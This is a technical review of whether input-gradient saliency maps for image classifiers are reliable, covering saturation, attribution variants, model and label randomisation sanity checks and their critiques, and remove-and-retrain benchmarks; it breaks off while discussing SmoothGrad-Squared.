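# Are input-gradient feature attributions reliable? Randomisation tests, random baselines and training-based fixes

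## What an input gradient measures and what is in dispute

A feature attribution is a score or rank for each part of a model's input, meant to measure how much that part mattered to one prediction. Input-gradient methods compute the scores by differentiating the model's output with respect to each part of the input, so a part scores high when a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. Most of the research deals with images, where the parts are pixels and the scores form a heat map, usually called a saliency map.

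Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied input gradients to deep image classifiers, and textbooks still teach the method. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the prediction is most sensitive to the pixels with the largest gradients, and those are the pixels the network is "looking at". Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity to a pixel shows that the network is "looking at" it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place such methods in research on why a model made a particular decision, as opposed to newer work on the mechanisms networks use to solve whole classes of problems.

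### From pixels to a heat map

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers, the pixel intensities, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A last step turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Write S(x) for the logit of the predicted class on image x. The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂S/∂x₁, ∂S/∂x₂ and so on, one for every number in the image. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 of them. Backpropagation, which also computes derivatives during training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods that alter one feature at a time need at least one run of the model per feature. Gradients owe much of their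 popularity to how little computation they need.

Simonyan and colleagues drew a map by taking the absolute value of each derivative and keeping the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. Sorting the coordinates by the size of their derivatives gives a ranking. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels have gradients so much larger than the rest that the map can look almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile. Whether to drop the signs depends on the data. Absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background can give negative gradients where a white ball on a dark one gives positive gradients. Dropping the signs changes the ranking, while capping changes how the map looks but not the ranking below the cap.

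The argument for reading gradients as importance starts from linear models. If S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the size of each weight measures how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. How far from the image the approximation holds matters a great deal.

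Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. They ran the maps through a colour-segmentation program and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The method was trained without location labels and had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable, and it suggests that large gradients tend to fall somewhere on the object. It doesn't support much more, because the segmentation step uses colour to extend a few bright pixels to the rest of the object.

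### A worked example, with saturation

Take a function of three inputs:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.2x₃

ReLU, the most common building block of image networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The first two terms therefore equal x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. They come from a small network in Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The third input is there for comparison.

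At the point (0.3, 0.4, 1), the output is 0.9 and the gradient is (1, 1, 0.2), so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. Ranking the inputs by gradient size puts x₁ and x₂ tied for first and x₃ last, which seems right.

At (1, 1, 1), the sum x₁ + x₂ is well past the ceiling, so small changes in either input don't affect the output. The output is 1.2 and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.2), which ranks x₃ first. Yet setting x₁ and x₂ to zero together would cut the output from 1.2 to 0.2, while setting x₃ to zero would cut it only to 1.0. The gradient is therefore zero for the two inputs that account for most of the output. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs because the function is flat in x₁ and x₂ at the point where the derivative is taken.

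A method that removes one input at a time would also give both inputs zero, because removing x₁ alone leaves x₂, which is enough to keep the output at its ceiling of 1.2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler case in which only the gradient fails. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) goes from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero. Removing x by setting it to 0 would show that it matters, because the output would fall from 1 to 0.

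### The variants

Several methods modify the plain gradient, some of them to deal with saturation and others to clean up the picture.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. Smilkov and colleagues point out that where black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

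Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline input x′, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to x:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property known as completeness. However, they depend on the baseline x′, which the user has to choose.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the image with random noise added, (1/n) Σ ∇S(x + noise). The SmoothGrad paper reports little visible change beyond about 50 copies.

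*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass. At each ReLU, it sets the signal to zero if the ReLU's input was negative or if the signal arriving from above is negative. The result looks crisp, but the paper acknowledges that it is no longer a true gradient.

For the function above, with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and noise of standard deviation 0.2, these methods give x₁, x₂ and x₃ the following scores.

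| Method | At (0.3, 0.4, 1) | At (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 1, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 |
| SmoothGrad (expected value) | 0.86, 0.86, 0.2 | about 0, about 0, 0.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2 |

Only Integrated Gradients recovers the saturated inputs, because its path passes through the region where they still affect the output. SmoothGrad would need much larger noise to reach that region. Guided backpropagation fails even at the unsaturated point, because the minus sign in front of the ReLU makes the gradient reaching the ReLU negative, and the method discards negative gradients.

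The table omits Grad-CAM because it works too differently from the methods listed there. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) differentiate the logit with respect to the feature maps of a late layer. Each feature map Aₖ is the grid of responses of one learned filter. They average the derivatives over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and the heat map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, so they stretch it to fit the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map by the output of guided backpropagation to restore fine detail.

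### The camel and the sand

Much of the dispute concerns the meaning of "discriminative", which is easy to misread as "relevant to the real object". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs can succeed by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on cows at the beach. The paper calls a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in future as it held in the past.

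In that dataset the sand is both spurious and discriminative. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, define discriminative features by splitting each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal predicts the label y as well as the whole image does, p(y | signal) = p(y | x), and the distractor carries no information about the label, p(y | distractor) = p(y). Among all splits that meet both conditions, they choose the one with the smallest signal. Sand that correlates with the label can't belong to the distractor, so it belongs to the signal, even if the camel's shape would have been enough to predict the label. The sky belongs to the distractor if it looks the same over cows and camels. If the dataset gained enough photographs of cows on beaches and camels in fields, the sand would become part of the distractor too. Whether a feature is discriminative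 therefore depends on the dataset, not on causation.

A heat map that highlights the sand may therefore be working correctly, since a developer needs to know when the network bases its decision on the landscape.

Such shortcuts also occur in practice. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. DeGrave and colleagues, cited in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), found that models trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on cues such as the source of the data rather than on signs of disease in the lungs. Researchers are still designing training methods to address the problem, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

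### Four questions that get run together

When someone calls a saliency map reliable, they may mean that it depends on the model, so the map should change when random weights replace the trained ones. A drawing of the edges in a photograph would not change, so it can't explain anything about the network, however sensible it looks. But dependence on the model isn't enough to make a map correct. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) depends entirely on f and still ranks the wrong input first.

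They may instead mean that the map shows what the model uses, which is called faithfulness. A map can be faithful to sensitivity or to contribution. A gradient measures sensitivity, the effect of a small change in the input from its current value. People who ask what mattered often want contribution, how much of the score came from this input compared with its absence. The two can differ even in a linear model, where a pixel with a large weight and a value of zero has a large gradient but contributes nothing.

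Whether the map shows what is informative about the label is a separate question, because it depends on the data as well as the model. Bhalla and colleagues connect it to faithfulness by arguing that a feature with no information about the label can't help to predict it, so an attribution should not call it important. That seems right for an ideal predictor, but real networks may react to uninformative features. Bhalla and colleagues note that painting the sky a uniform colour may change a prediction drastically even where the sky was irrelevant, because the network has never seen such a picture. If a network's logit does react to small changes in the sky, a gradient map that marks the sky is correct about the function but useless as a guide to the task, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to blame the map or the model. A faithful map can also leave out a highly informative part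 of the picture, such as the hump when the network relies on sand alone.

The last question is stability, meaning whether the map stays nearly the same when the image changes too little for a person to see. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image in a random direction by so little that the start and end points looked identical to a person and the network classified every step correctly. The partial derivatives for a single pixel still fluctuated sharply along the way. They suspected that such meaningless local fluctuations cause the speckle in raw gradient maps, though they allowed that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. Stability alone is weak evidence that a map is reliable, since a blank map is also perfectly stable.

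### Assumption (A) and the puzzle

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, stated the belief behind gradient maps as a testable assumption. Their Assumption (A) is that coordinates with larger input gradient magnitude are more relevant to the model's prediction than those with smaller magnitude. The gradient is that of the predicted class's logit, and its sign is ignored.

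The wording suggests faithfulness, but the abstract states the same assumption as gradients "noisily highlight discriminative task-relevant features", which concerns information about the label. The two versions agree when a model uses all the informative features and no others. Otherwise, evidence against one version may not count against the other, and several of the disagreements in this field result from this difference.

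Shah and colleagues also point to two earlier results that seem to conflict. Plain gradients pass the randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018, which several better-looking variants fail. But when Hooker and colleagues deleted highly ranked pixels and retrained the model, plain gradients did no better than a random ranking. Both results can be true, because a map can depend on every weight in the network and still rank the wrong pixels highly, but the second is a poor result for a method meant to identify the important pixels.

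People who act on the maps have the most to lose if the maps are wrong. Zhang and colleagues list debugging and user trust among the uses of feature attribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues imagine a network that reads medical images and shows the doctor which part of the scan led to its recommendation. Suppose X-rays from one hospital carry a printed marker, and a classifier has learned to associate it with disease. If the marker raises the score until it levels off, the gradient at the marker may be close to zero, and the map may highlight only the lungs. The doctor would then trust a classifier they should doubt. A developer can make the opposite mistake and waste time removing a background cue that a sound model never relied on.

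Inspecting the map more closely won't reveal either error. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a strange attribution could come from a fault in the model or in the attribution method, and that it is hard to tell which. Comparing the map with another method's output doesn't help much either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method builds in assumptions about what importance means, and that users rarely see these assumptions.

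## Tests that randomise the model or its labels

A map that explains a network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The weight test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the label test trains a second network on shuffled labels. Both tests check only whether a map depends on the model, and later papers dispute whether they establish even that.

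### The procedure

In the weight test, the experimenter computes a trained network's attribution map for an image, randomises some of the weights, recomputes the map for the same image and measures how similar the two maps are. The cascading version randomises the layers one after another, from the one that produces the logits down to the input, until no learned weights remain. This shows how the map degrades along with the network. The independent version randomises each layer separately, while the others keep their trained weights, to show which layers the map depends on.

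In the label test, the experimenter permutes the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a network until it predicts the permuted labels of more than 95% of the training images. The network can only do this by memorising the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. The experimenter then compares its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's explanation is the same whether the network was trained on the random diagnoses or the true ones, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

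The weight test used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, whose weights were randomised in 17 steps. It also used smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The label test used only the smaller networks.

The researchers measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, one computed on the signed scores and one on their absolute values. A correlation of 1 means the maps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares matching patches of the two maps by their means, variances and covariance. The fourth is the correlation between the maps' histograms of edge directions (HOG).

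### Which methods passed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test, as their maps did not change however much of the network was random. In one case, a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and a network with the same architecture but completely random weights produced guided backpropagation maps that were almost impossible to tell apart. In the label test, guided backpropagation did produce a different map, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

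Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception v3, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the attribution maps, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the attributions before and after randomisation stayed high. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

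The evidence that guided Grad-CAM fails the randomisation tests is weaker than the evidence that guided backpropagation does. In NIPS's published reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a referee observed that the submission's guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to its guided backpropagation maps. They should have differed, because guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, which was zero in some corners. Also, if the Grad-CAM map changes under randomisation, its product with a fixed map should normally change too. The comment concerned the submitted version, so it doesn't show that the published result has the same fault, but it is a reason to replicate that result.

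### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues explain the failures by comparison with an edge detector, a program that marks where brightness changes sharply, using no model or training data. Its output still resembles some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, and its edges often fall on the object the network named. A person who expects to see a bird and finds its outline highlighted may take this as confirmation.

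A very small network shows how edges can get into a gradient map. It slides one 3×3 filter w over a greyscale image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Each pixel that isn't near the border affects nine of these positions. Its gradient is the sum of the filter weights at those positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform patch of sky, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, which gives a different sum. The edges therefore show up even if the filter is random.

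One referee objected that a network like this is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map that shows edges may describe it correctly. That objection seems right. A map's resemblance to an edge detector's output is grounds for suspicion, but the evidence that guided backpropagation depends little on the learned weights comes from the test that randomises the weights.

### Signs, black pixels and the input multiplier

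Earlier in 2018, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, had reported a broader finding, that random and trained networks gave visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly's short reply, *A Note about* (2018), traced the finding for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis.

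The first choice was to take absolute values, which treats evidence for a class and evidence against it the same. The second was to include pixels whose score is always zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero whatever the network does. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Sundararajan and Taly generated random positive vectors and found that two of them have a rank correlation above 0.8 when they share zeros in just half their entries.

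On 50 MNIST images, the correlation fell to 0 when they kept the signs. When they used absolute values and only the non-black pixels, it fell sharply and then levelled off around 0.4. They explained that multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424, because both products contain the image. They added that none of this shows the method is trustworthy.

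*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the workshop paper and addressed these points. It reports correlations with and without signs, and confirms that the input dominates the product of a sparse image and a random gradient. Adebayo and colleagues still warned about visual inspection, because an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. The signed scores of Integrated Gradients depend on the model, but a picture that drops the signs can hide this.

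In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier (x − x′) to measure its effect. On an Inception network, leaving it out cut the SSIM between the original and randomised maps to about half, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards.

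They also ran the test on text, using BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The typical similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplier. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the user adds up the scores over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and the list has no visible outline to preserve. The same method can therefore fail the test on photographs and pass it on sentences. The samples were small (ten random trials per layer and averages over ten inputs), but the cancellation and the lack of an outline make the difference plausible.

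### Whether the task decides the result

A network trained on MNIST responds to the digit because it determines the label, but a random network may respond to it only because there is nothing else in the image. The two networks' attribution maps would then look alike even if the attribution method were perfect. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps.

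They built tasks in which a trained network's maps should differ from a random network's. In one, they removed the bottom half from 50% of the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. On a whole digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST images and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and each one's maps highlighted the object it was trained to recognise.

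The most realistic version used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. After fine-tuning, the network was about 77% accurate. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of a pretrained network that had not been fine-tuned highlighted both halves. This held for both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, so Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

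These experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, which rules out the strongest reading of the 2018 result. But the original failure remains. Plain gradients changed on the same ordinary tasks where guided backpropagation stayed the same, so the task alone can't explain the difference. The evidence from these experiments is also mainly example maps, without similarity scores.

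The label test has a related weakness. The NIPS referee who objected to the edge-detector argument also suggested that the same features may help a network both to memorise an image and to classify it. The strokes of a 3, for example, are useful for both. Some overlap between the maps would then be correct, although the referee agreed that one would hope to see a difference.

### Noise that passes and structure that survives

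Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, offer an explanation of why plain gradients change so much. They began with a conflict between the weight test and a second test, in which they blurred patches of each image in the order given by its map and recorded how fast the predicted probability fell. They used three ImageNet networks and, according to the 2022 preprint, averaged over 1,000 validation images. Guided backpropagation did badly in the weight test but clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the blurring test. So did several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer.

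One cause lies in the similarity measure. For a patch in two maps with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, SSIM is

[(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given patch means and non-negative covariance, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Unrelated noise has zero covariance. A noisy method therefore gets a good score whether or not its noise has anything to do with the model, and gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to behave much like noise.

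A method that assigns each pixel a random number would pass the model randomisation test with close to the best possible score, because its maps from before and after the network is randomised would be unrelated. For calibration, Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of Gaussian noise and found a rank correlation of 0.0002 with signs and 0.0004 without, and an SSIM of 0.0002.

A careful experimenter might notice that this random map also changes when the network stays the same. Using the network's weights as the seed of the random number generator fixes this. The map is then identical every time for a given network and changes completely when the weights do. It passes the weight test, and also the label test because training on shuffled labels produces different weights, even though it contains no information about which pixels matter.

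Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map should give the lake a score near zero in both cases, and these shared zeros make the two maps more similar. When the researchers kept the lower layers of VGG-16, an older image network, and randomised everything from layer 12 up, the LRP maps still marked faces and golf balls and left out grass and water.

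Large activations tend to survive too. Take two groups of inputs to a neuron, where every value in one group is at least K times every value in the other, and draw the neuron's weights at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. Binder and colleagues bound the probability that the small values contribute more than the large ones when the large ones contribute positively. For groups of equal size it is at most

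½ − arctan(K)/π

which comes to about 3% for K = 10. Regions that strongly activated the last trained layer will therefore usually still dominate the output of the random layers above it.

Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomising a layer in the last block left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their original values. Because the model had barely changed, an attribution map that stayed nearly the same was accurate.

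These arguments apply best when much of the network is still trained. They explain less about the bone X-ray, where guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map after every weight had been randomised. The blurring test is also imperfect, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because it gives the network images unlike any it was trained on. They advise using the weight test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, and never to rank methods by the size of the effect.

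### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) call the weight test the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they propose two new versions intended to make the scores more meaningful.

Smooth MPRT averages out noise in the attribution maps before comparing them. For both the original and the randomised network, it makes N copies of the image with random noise added, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. It then compares the two averages using SSIM. The scores changed little beyond N = 50. The experimenters also randomised the layers from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers could not pass structure to random upper ones.

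Smoothing increased the measured similarity between the gradient methods' maps before and after randomisation, which made these methods look worse. Guided backpropagation's similarity scores hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only some of the original gap.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps with each other at all. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The test result is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network:

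(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The reasoning is that a random network makes less definite predictions, so a faithful map should become less orderly. This version needs only two maps per image.

The rankings changed a good deal. Guided backpropagation moved above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps, which Hedström and colleagues included as a control, consistently ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below them. No method ranked best on every dataset and network.

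The weight-seeded noise map still passes Smooth MPRT, because it is the same for every noisy copy of an image and averaging leaves it unchanged. Under Efficient MPRT it scores about zero, because noise spreads over the bins in the same way before and after randomisation. Efficient MPRT is an improvement in this respect, but the rise in entropy it measures depends only on the distribution of scores, so shuffling the scores among the pixels would not change it.

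Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests by measuring how much their results changed under small and large disturbances. A perfect test, with stable results under small disturbances and strong changes under large ones, would score 1. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. At least one revised test scored higher than the original in every combination, but often by less than the variation between runs.

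The order of randomisation also mattered. Randomising a single layer at either end of the network reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance, but every method's map changed more when randomisation started at the input. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected when randomisation started at the output, then responded clearly. Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested passes if passing only requires the map to change.

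### Shifting the input instead

The opposite check changes something that should make no difference and asks whether the map stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. A neuron in the first layer computes wᵀx + b. If its bias becomes b − wᵀm, then on the shifted input it computes

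wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

Everything after that is identical, so the two networks give the same predictions and have the same gradients. The researchers did this with an MNIST network that was 98.3% accurate, shifting the pixel values from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0].

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input did not. Under the old coding, the black background is 0, so its score is zero, and a white stroke is 1, so its score equals its gradient. Under the new coding, the background is −1 and the stroke is 0, so the scores move from the digit to the background although the function has not changed. SmoothGrad passes the test if the method it averages does, and fails otherwise.

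Integrated Gradients failed with a zero baseline and passed with a black baseline, which shifts with the pixel coding. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a picture of a chequered box, and the box appeared in the map for every baseline they tried. Shifting the baseline by the same picture would restore the original map exactly, because the second network computes the same function at shifted points. But the user would need to know which shift took place, and in practice the choice of baseline is often a convention.

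Plain gradients pass both the shift test and the 2018 weight test, but guided backpropagation shows why the two tests can't replace each other. It did badly in the weight test, yet it passes the shift test because it uses only the weights and the pattern of active neurons, which the shift doesn't change.

### How researchers use the tests in 2026

Randomisation is now a routine check for new attribution methods and applications, though researchers carry it out in different ways. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image classifier that produces its own explanation map as part of its computation. After full randomisation, the patch rankings in the old and new maps were negatively correlated, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The two maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same direction, which by itself would look like a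 clear failure.

Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values, because their large common background outweighs the differences. The paper rightly concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable here. Someone who reported only one of these numbers could have reached either verdict, depending on which number they chose.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the weight test to Integrated Gradients for a model of the Earth's weather and climate. It randomises the weights with five seeds and compares the trained model's map with the random model's. It also compares each map with the input itself, to help show whether the input multiplier causes any similarity. The results held for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 predictions with the largest errors.

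*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation between its maps before and after randomisation. The weight-seeded noise map would score nearly 1, the maximum. This is harmless if the score is used only to detect failures, but it would mislead anyone who used the score to choose the best method.

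### A ranking and its reverse

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" should be qualified, since a faithful map may rightly keep much of its structure if the network keeps much of its behaviour after randomisation. The defensible requirement is that a map must be able to change when the function it explains changes.

A method can meet this requirement even if it ranks features in the wrong order. Suppose that a gradient map ranks the pixels of a camel photograph, and that its rank correlation with the map of a randomised network is 0.05. Reversing both rankings, so that the pixels with the smallest gradients come first, leaves the correlation at exactly 0.05. If the original method passes, the reversed method therefore passes with the same score, although at most one of them can be right about whether the sand matters more than the sky.

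Telling a ranking from its reverse requires altering the pixels it ranks highest and checking how the predictions change. Plain gradients did poorly against random rankings in such tests.

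## Tests that remove features and compare with a random ranking

If a ranking puts the most important pixels first, deleting its top pixels should reduce a classifier's accuracy more than deleting the same number at random. But it is hard to decide which classifier's accuracy to measure after the deletion.

### Lost information or unfamiliar images

The test that takes the least computation replaces the top-ranked pixels with a constant colour and runs the same network again, without retraining. Accuracy may fall because those pixels carried information the network needed, or because the network performs poorly on images full of grey specks, which were absent from its training data. The size of this second effect also depends on the replacement colour. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found this with breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. When they replaced regions with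 black, every attribution method scored close to a random ranking.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy after removing pixels can be explained by lost information. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, then replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. Accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Lost information can therefore account for only about 13 points of the 76-point drop.

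They also built an artificial dataset with sixteen features, only four of which carry information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the twelve uninformative features first. When they deleted features in this order without retraining the linear model, accuracy fell quickly, so a useless ranking looked good. When they retrained the model after each deletion, accuracy held until they had deleted all twelve.

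### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues called their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each with the average colour. The experimenter then trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images, with lower accuracy indicating a better ranking.

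They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels from ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds, labelled by species), and trained five networks for each setting. Two of the rankings, a random one and one from a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector), were controls that don't depend on the network. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the new networks with 90% of the pixels removed.

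| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

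Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking at every fraction of pixels removed, on all three datasets. The paper describes guided backpropagation in the same way, but in its figures guided backpropagation beat the random ranking on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

Two later papers repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with similar results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall under Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better in both that paper and *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019).

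The result for plain gradients depends on whether the ranking uses the gradient's sign. Hooker and colleagues sorted the pixels by signed score, so pixels with large negative gradients were removed last. Simonyan and colleagues' maps ignore the sign. Assumption (A) does too, and under it such pixels would be among the most important in the image.

In the paper's supplementary figures, a new network given only the top tenth of pixels by signed gradient reached 67.63% accuracy on ImageNet, and one given only the bottom tenth reached 66.75%. A random tenth gave about 63.5%. Both ends of the ranking were more useful than a random sample, as one would expect if only the size of a gradient matters, not its sign. Food 101 and Birdsnap show the same pattern with wider gaps.

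In ROAR, the plain gradient ranking did slightly better than random when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which sorts the pixels in the same order as absolute values. The well-known finding that gradients are no better than a random guess therefore applies to signed gradients, not to their magnitudes. Still, such a small advantage is disappointing for a method meant to find the most important pixels.

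### Why the averaged variants did so well

Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad maps beat a random ranking by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared computes the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image, squares each gradient and averages the results. VarGrad takes the variance of the 15 gradients. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the two methods give almost the same values wherever the average gradient is close to zero.

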